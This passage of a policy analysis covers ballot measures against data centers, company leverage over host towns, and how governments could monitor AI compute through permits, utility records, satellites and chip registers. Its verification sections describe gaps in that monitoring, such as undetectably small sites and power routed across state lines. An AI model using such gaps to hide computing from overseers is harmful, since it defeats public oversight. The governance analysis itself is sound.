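Press reports give different totals for ballot measures on data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. According to Greenwood, the election reference site Ballotpedia also tracked 41 and found that the restrictive side won 40, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Rogelberg, the polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 45 measures, and Harwood was again the industry's only win.

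The wording of the questions probably explains the difference. Miklian counts only questions specifically about data centers. Harwood's amendment would have required extra review for any large industrial project. A measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, requires voter approval for development costing more than $450 million on a former industrial site, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and its title does not mention data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists no other measure from North Dakota or Wisconsin, so leaving out the Harwood and Janesville measures reduces the press count from 41 measures in ten states to 39 in eight.

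Miklian's remaining three questions probably come from Wilmington, Ohio, where voters decided four separate rezonings on one ballot. If the press counted Wilmington once, the lists match. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also counts voter-approval requirements "written to stop a data center", which would help explain its higher total.

Harwood was a limited victory for the industry because the amendment applied only to future projects. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the review requirements would have cost too much for a city of Harwood's size. The regional chamber of commerce and a coalition of residents paid for mailers against the amendment, Minot Daily News reports.

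The restrictive side's victories also differ in what they settled. Thirty-two of Miklian's 42 questions were binding. Twenty-six of those imposed bans, moratoria or conditions, mostly on future projects. The other six concerned permissions or arrangements for development, and voters rejected them all. In Wilmington, residents prevailed by the test for political control when they overturned the rezoning of four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center, directly rejecting a project that the council had approved.

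Earlier votes in 2026 show the same difference. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centers permanently, and the developer of a project there withdrew (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to give themselves a veto over large tax incremental districts. But the city already had a data center project by Vantage, and the vote restricted only future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*).

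Opponents' record of 40 wins in 41 contests is less surprising because they helped choose which contests took place. They usually have to collect signatures to get a vote, and they fail where they have too little support or the law doesn't allow one. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a data center site gathered about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, the city refused to accept a referendum on a data center's tax incentives, and a judge agreed that the ordinance could not go to voters. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed a contested data center ordinance before residents could vote on it, though the mayor pointed out that the council could re-enact it at its next meeting.

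In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that industry-funded political groups linked to Leading the Future spent millions on the November elections with few results. In Ohio, the group Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments restricting large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the five-member utility commission and took control of it for the first time since 1996.

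### Why the threat to leave fails

A company's threat to build elsewhere can worry a mayor more than it worries some residents. Imagine a town of 1,000 households and a campus that would pay $2 million a year in taxes, or $2,000 per household. If the company goes elsewhere, the mayor loses $2 million a year that would have helped balance the budget. But a family that would pay more than $2,000 a year to avoid the noise and traffic is better off.

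Factory owners could use this threat on residents as well as officials, because many residents expected to work at the factory. Miklian points out that few residents expect to work at a data center, so the threat works mainly on officials, who usually make the decision, and on landowners with a sale pending. Voters can punish officials afterward, but not always in time to change the deal. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed several council members in April 2026 after they had supported a data center, Mural reports, but the city's agreement with the developer fixes payments for 25 years.

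A company regains leverage over a town if it can deal with a neighboring government instead, as Google did in Osage County, Oklahoma. The town's residents would then get the traffic without the payments, so an opponent who expects the data center to be built anyway may prefer to have it inside the town, where the council can set conditions.

A lawsuit like the one in Saline Township threatens even people who want nothing from the company. Developers have also sued Chatham County, North Carolina, to overturn a local zoning decision.

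Each new moratorium makes leaving harder for the company too, because it has fewer places to go. But about 2,800 American counties had no restriction on record in October 2026. The company's real constraint is the number of sites with enough power, and many of those may be in counties without restrictions.

### Zeewolde

The Netherlands had a similar fight before the current AI boom. Meta wanted to build the country's largest data center on 166 hectares of farmland outside Zeewolde, a town of about 23,000 people east of Amsterdam. The council approved the zoning plan 11 to 8 in December 2021. Opponents objected to the loss of farmland and to one company taking so much renewable electricity.

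Three months later, a local party that opposed the data center won the most seats in local elections. The national government owned part of the land, and the Dutch Senate urged it to use its powers to delay the project. Meta paused its plans at the end of March 2022 and abandoned them that July.

Meta could not persuade Zeewolde's new majority by threatening to leave, because those voters wanted it to leave. But the vote was only part of what stopped the project. The old council had already changed the zoning, and a new one might have struggled to undo that without paying compensation. The state's ownership of land gave national politicians another way to block the project, which few American towns could count on. The timing of the election also mattered, because two years later Meta might have had buildings on the site.

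### Projects that the counts miss

Every count of wins and losses includes only projects or disputes that somebody recorded. A developer may learn that a county's council is hostile and look elsewhere without filing anything, in which case residents have won without knowing it. A council may also approve a project quietly, as Beaver Dam's did, leaving no dispute to record. Nobody knows which is more common, so the true rate of community success could be higher or lower than the recorded rate.

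Moratoria that exempt existing projects make communities look more successful than they are. Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously in June 2026 for a 150-day pause that exempts existing projects. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that proposed moratoria had failed in very few places, including Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas. Councils can pass a moratorium more easily when it doesn't affect current applicants. In Independence, the moratorium exempts the city's current project, a data center that the cloud company Nebius is developing. Miklian counts that project among the 110 that faced an early restriction, and removing it widens the estimated construction gap slightly, to 8.76 points.

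Some projects listed as cancelled have continued. Clark and colleagues counted at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021, and they name Amazon's Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona, as one stopped over water use. Tucson's council refused in August 2025 to annex the site and supply it with water. The refusal led the developer, Beale Infrastructure, to change the design to use far less water, but the project continued under the jurisdiction of Pima County, whose board had already agreed to sell the land.

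Applied Digital's move from Fargo to Harwood shows what should worry host communities most. After Fargo held to its terms, the company left and built its campus ten miles away in Harwood, a much smaller town. Counting the two places separately would make Fargo a success, or at least not a defeat, even though the campus went ahead.

Moves like this also distort comparisons of construction rates. If a county adopts a moratorium and the developer takes its project to the next county, the first county has a project that never started and the second has one that did. The move lowers the first county's rate and raises the second's without changing the number of data centers in the country. Miklian says that separating abandoned projects from relocated ones will take longer follow-up. Until someone does that, the figures can show that many communities keep data centers out, but not how many of those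 projects a weaker government then accepted.

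## What this means for oversight of compute

When a developer gives up on a strict town and builds in a more accommodating one, public authorities elsewhere may lose information. Permit files, utility records and planning documents are often the best public evidence of where AI companies keep their computers. Oversight of compute is the ability of public authorities to know where large AI computing takes place, who uses it and for what, and to restrict or stop it. It involves four tasks:

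- Locating sites. An authority has to know where the chips are, including any that their owner would rather hide.
- Knowing users. AI developers often rent chips from the companies that own them, so an address does not identify the developer.
- Checking reports. If a company reports how many chips it has or what it trains on them, somebody must be able to compare the report with independent evidence.
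- Restricting or stopping use. An authority may want to cap the computing that goes into one model, or switch off a site whose owner breaks the rules.

### Why compute has seemed easier to watch than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for monitoring compute. The paper compares compute with the other inputs to AI systems and finds that compute scores highest on all four properties it considers.

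| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easily outsiders can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| How easily an authority can keep people from using it | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| How easily anyone can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| How far a few suppliers control it | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Compute is relatively easy to oversee because chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else. Large numbers of chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity that are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide were larger than 100 megawatts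 in 2023. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Sastry and colleagues write that governments could use control over compute to see who is building advanced AI, to steer chips toward some projects rather than others, and to enforce rules by cutting off violators. They also describe limits to this approach. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a regulator who watches compute will see development much better than use. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Powers to track and switch off computers threaten privacy and could concentrate control over AI in a few hands, so Sastry and colleagues propose leaving small-scale computing alone.

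### Verification since 2024

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates an inspector's task of confirming the computing that companies declare from that of ruling out undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Security features in the chips could log what the chips do, devices on the network could record the data passing between them, and sensors could check whether power use fits the declared work. The other three sources are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Governments could use these three soon, but determined cheats could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

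The simplest method is physical inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous on-site checks, and owners would have to switch off any AI chips whose use the treaty's technical body could not verify. As a precedent for constant monitoring of private business, the draft cites the American rule that meat plants may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site.

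An inspector who counts chips needs a list to check them against. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes comparing the serial numbers on a random sample of exported chips with those that companies report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. Owners can still fool an inspector, and the paper cites as an example the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

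Some sites are also harder to inspect than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists two rules that would help. One would keep AI chips apart from other power-hungry computing, because otherwise a building's total power use would reveal little about the AI work. The other would keep AI chips away from sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might learn secrets. xAI's campuses in Memphis and Southaven are far from meeting the second rule. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that they host classified work for the US military, the training of xAI's own models, and chips that xAI has agreed to rent to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI.

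Smaller undeclared sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. A site of that size needs a cooling plant that looks out of place beside a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

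A company might use small sites for distributed training, in which groups of chips in different places each train a copy of a model and periodically combine their results. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity records could expose such groups. The study starts with 16 H100s, about the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. They would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as 20 American households. Few businesses use power that steadily, so a utility that looked for high, flat consumption would notice most such groups if they had their own meters.

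Utilities already look for customers with unusual electricity use, for reasons unrelated to compute. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, combined readings from about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, many of them drawing about as much power as 16 H100s. It cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In 2025 a California judge found that the Sacramento program broke state privacy law, so methods that work technically may still be illegal.

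Chips inside a larger business's building would be harder to find. Parshall estimates that inspectors would often need to make about as many visits as the federal workplace safety agency, which makes about 30,000 a year. Larger groups of chips could be hidden in fewer places. Training a model with 10^27 operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only around fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to mask that load.

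### What California and New York require

Two states have passed similar laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

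| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required, with yearly review | Required, with yearly review |
| Report to the state after a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another schedule | Every three months, or on another schedule |
| Registration | None | Names, owners and office addresses, renewed every two years |
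| Incident reports open to records requests | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |

Neither law requires a developer to list its data centers or say how many chips each one holds, and neither state gives inspectors a right to enter them. New York asks for the addresses of a company's main office and its offices in the state, but not of its data centers. The New York regulator can add questions to the registration form, so it may be able to ask for data center addresses without a new law.

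A site too small for satellites to detect reliably can also train a model that the laws cover. By Parshall's figures, 2,000 H100s drawing about 3 megawatts could perform 10^26 operations in two years.

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of very large clusters. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

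California regulates data center sites through other laws. On September 21, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills on data centers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). Companies that propose data centers must now tell local governments and water suppliers how much water they expect to use and how they plan for drought, and they must pay for the upgrades needed to supply that water. CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* describes the package as strengthening communities' control over electricity, land and water. California's emergency services office learns about models and local water suppliers learn about data centers, but neither learns which models run in which data centers, and neither set of laws requires anyone to combine the information.

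### What a host government can see and do

Local offices collect a lot of information about data centers for purposes unrelated to AI. Their powers differ by state, and a state agency or private utility holds some of them instead of the town.

| Office | What it can learn | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Air regulator | Number and size of generators and turbines, and the owner's name | Refuse or limit a permit, or fine the owner |
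| Electric utility | Power requested, and power used hour by hour | Delay a connection, or enforce limits in the contract |
| Building department | Floor plans, number of buildings, electrical and cooling equipment | Stop construction, or refuse to let the owner occupy a building |
| Fire inspector | Fuel, batteries and wiring, seen in person | Order repairs, or close an unsafe building |
| Water supplier | Gallons requested and used | Cap use, or decline to expand service |
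| Tax assessor | What the owner says its computers cost, and when it bought them | Audit the figures |
| Council or planning board | Whatever the application must contain | Attach conditions, or refuse |

The tax assessor's records may be the closest thing a local government has to a register of chips. Prince William County, Virginia, for example, needs the purchase price of every computer it taxes. Such records are normally confidential. A county that accepts a flat payment in lieu of taxes has less reason to collect this information, so a tax deal can leave it with less information as well as less revenue.

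A council could also attach conditions that require developers to disclose more than these records show. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, requires its data center developers to report their energy use every year, and a council could use a similar clause to require the names of large tenants or the number of chips. A developer might object that zoning law lets a council regulate land use but not computer use. The same clause would be easier to defend in a tax agreement, since the company can decline it.

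None of these offices can see the model. A fire inspector who walks through a data center sees racks of servers, which look much the same whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. At xAI's first Memphis site, the customer of record for the utility, MLGW, is CTC Property LLC, an xAI subsidiary, according to Measured AI. MLGW could know exactly how much power the building draws without learning from its records that Anthropic rents chips there.

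### Finding data centers from local records

Epoch AI depends heavily on local records. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that it used land use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, at 691 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes another search. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then confirmed the likely buildings by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

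Permits also let researchers check what they infer from the images. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated from the size of their fans that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. At 3 gallons a minute and about 4.4 kilowatts per ton of cooling, that comes to roughly 212 megawatts.

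As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It misses some data centers because they are too small or obscure to attract attention, or because local governments do not put permits online. Even if Epoch AI analyzes a building perfectly, it may not know who uses the building, because agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

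Local records can also show whether a company is keeping to its limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis site in spring 2025. The permit that the county granted that July covers 15, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Without a permit, a photograph can't show whether there are too many turbines. MLGW had also published a map of the site's substations, which helped in estimating the power supply.

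### The argument that company power weakens oversight

The case for treating company power over host communities as a problem for AI oversight has four premises:

1. Overseers need facts and levers that exist at data center sites.
2. Host governments hold some of those facts and levers.
3. Company power makes host governments less able or less willing to use them.
4. Other overseers cannot make up the loss.

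If all four are true, company power over host communities weakens oversight of compute. Each of them is open to a serious objection.

### Tracking chips without the town

Governments may be able to track AI chips without access to the data centers. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten think a register could track each new chip from production to installation. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Cloud companies know which customers rent their chips, and a law could require them to report the largest customers. Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working unless their owner renews a license.

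These methods would reveal far more than a county's files about who uses compute. They are less useful for finding the chips, because knowing that a company owns a million chips does not show where it keeps them. Even with a register, someone has to visit the listed sites to confirm that the chips are there. If other controls fail, Koopmanschap and Barten propose shutting down the whole facility by cutting its power, which is also easiest to do at the site.

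Most of the need for site visits therefore remains despite the objection, but a federal inspector could read the serial numbers just as well as someone from the town.

### Towns without a mandate

Voters do not elect county commissioners to regulate AI, and few counties employ anyone who could judge whether a training run is dangerous. Even governments with far larger budgets struggle to compete with companies for AI specialists, as Faivre and Cen point out. In California, SB 53 also overrides local laws passed after January 1, 2025 that regulate frontier developers, according to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*. A California city can still refuse a data center because of its noise or water use, but it probably cannot write its own AI safety rules.

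This is a strong objection to the idea that towns should use their powers to control AI. A council that refuses a data center to protect its water supply stops a careful developer as readily as a reckless one, so any benefit for AI safety would be accidental.

The objection is much weaker against the claim that towns hold useful facts. Epoch AI could use the Omaha cooling permit whether or not the officials who handled it understood machine learning. Utilities do have relevant expertise, because spotting unusual customers is part of their ordinary work, and Parshall's method would rely on their records.

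### Towns that resist

If companies rarely have power over the communities that host them, that power cannot do much harm to oversight. Miklian counted hundreds of local restrictions, which suggests that many communities can resist. A company's taxes can also pay for inspectors, and a developer that wants a tax abatement may accept reporting requirements in return.

When a community refuses a data center, overseers learn nothing about the chips, which may go somewhere else. The communities that accept data centers are the ones that matter for oversight, and companies have often reduced the public record there, including through nondisclosure agreements. Meta withheld electricity figures in Louisiana, and Fundamental Data filed a blacked-out permit application in West Virginia.

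xAI also left a host government with less information by powering its second Memphis data center from a gas plant across the state line in Southaven. TechSpot quotes Epoch AI's researchers as saying xAI chose this arrangement "possibly to obtain faster regulatory approval". According to Measured AI, a subsidiary registered in Nevada operates the data center, and another registered in Wyoming holds the gas plant. The health department in Memphis did not decide on the Mississippi turbines, and MLGW's meter records almost none of the power the computers use. A search of grid records like the one Parshall proposes would miss the site, but satellite images would show it.

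Most of these cases involve influence or avoidance rather than political control. In Starbase, however, SpaceX employees run the city government that would oversee a SpaceX data center. State permits would be the main public record of the data center that company employees did not oversee.

### Federal agencies that can act directly

Congress could oversee large data centers without relying on towns, by requiring companies to register them and admit inspectors, much as it does for meat plants. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires some data centers that receive American chips to keep inventories and report twice a year. At a few sites, the federal government also has some control over the electricity supply. The Tennessee Valley Authority's board must approve any firm supply above 100 megawatts, and it voted on xAI's first Memphis site in November 2024 and again in February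 2026. Federal inspectors could have more expertise than county officials, and a company could not avoid them by moving to another county.

This shows that the argument's last premise is false as stated, because a national regulator could replace what towns provide, though none has done so yet. Congress has not replaced the reporting rule that Trump revoked, and the new state laws do not require companies to report where their chips are.

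The federal government also has reasons to leave a company alone. In Southaven, the Justice Department cited the military's use of xAI's model when it tried to end a lawsuit over the gas turbines. A county that depends on the same company for taxes may be no more willing to act. But the two governments want different things from the company, so one may ask questions the other avoids.

Until a federal or state agency keeps its own record of data center sites, the public has less evidence of where AI computing takes place, and whether companies' statements about it are true, when companies weaken host governments. Company power over towns has much less effect on what the public knows about who uses the chips or what they train, because towns rarely had that information. If Congress created a register with regular inspections, company power over towns would still matter to residents, but it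 would matter much less to oversight of compute.

### Laws that create a right to compute

State legislatures can also limit oversight without any pressure on a particular town. In April 2025 Montana enacted the Right to Compute Act, the first state law establishing such a right. It requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts usually reserve a test this strict for laws that burden basic rights such as free speech, and governments often fail it. An ordinary zoning decision needs only a reasonable basis.

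The compelling interests listed in the act include preventing nuisances from physical data center infrastructure, so a Montana county should still be able to act against noise or fumes. The act also requires a risk management policy when an AI system controls critical infrastructure.

It is unclear how much the law would limit oversight. A council that refuses a building permit does not forbid anyone to own computers, and a rule that makes a company report its chips does not obviously restrict their use. A cap on the computing used for one model, or an order to shut down a site, would be a direct restriction, and the state would have to justify it under the strict test. The law therefore threatens the state's power to limit or stop computing more than its power to monitor it. The law does not bind the federal government, and a later legislature can repeal it.

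Supporters, including the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, want to protect people's property and speech from officials who might restrict access to computers. Their worry has some basis, since the draft treaty would require owners to register groups of as few as 16 advanced chips. But the right covers both laptops and gigawatt campuses, while Sastry and colleagues would regulate only the campuses. The American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, has published a model bill similar to Montana's, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have introduced similar measures.

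### Moratoria as a way to slow AI

Some opponents of data centers want to slow AI itself. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* that communities across California were moving to ban or pause data centers when Newsom signed the September laws. Whatever reasons a council gives for a local moratorium, someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may see it as the only available way to slow AI down. Sastry and colleagues list changing the pace of AI progress among the things governments could do through compute.

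The main reason to doubt that local moratoria limit compute is that blocked projects move elsewhere. Suppose developers plan to add 20 gigawatts of data centers over two years, and moratoria block 2 gigawatts. If four out of five blocked projects find another site within six months, 1.6 gigawatts arrive up to six months late and 0.4 gigawatts, or 2 percent of the plan, are never built. These figures are only an illustration, but the effect stays small unless moratoria cover most of the places with spare power or blocked projects take much longer to relocate.

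Companies can also get more computing from the sites they already have. By Parshall's figures, Nvidia's newer GB200 servers use roughly half as much power as H100 servers for the same computing. An owner who replaces H100s with them could nearly double a building's computing capacity without new land or a new power connection. A pause on new applications does not prevent this, and it protects companies that already have data centers from competition by those that do not.

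Moratoria may still slow AI somewhat. Companies pay heavily to open data centers a few months earlier, so even a short delay costs them something. A statewide moratorium such as New York's is harder to avoid than a county's, and a national one would leave companies with only sites abroad. Votes in hundreds of counties may also push state and federal lawmakers to act, which could affect AI more than the moratoria themselves.

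Scattered local moratoria could weaken oversight of compute. They may push projects from places where residents follow every permit to places where local governments have small staffs and publish few records. Some projects may go abroad, where American officials would know less about them. Faivre and Cen make a similar point about taxes on electricity or water, which might lead AI companies to "shop" for the cheapest jurisdiction or move computing offshore.

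A pause would help oversight more if the council used it to write disclosure rules requiring future applicants to name their tenants and publish their power use. A company could still avoid one county's rules by building in the next. A state rule would be harder to avoid, and California already has a disclosure rule for water.
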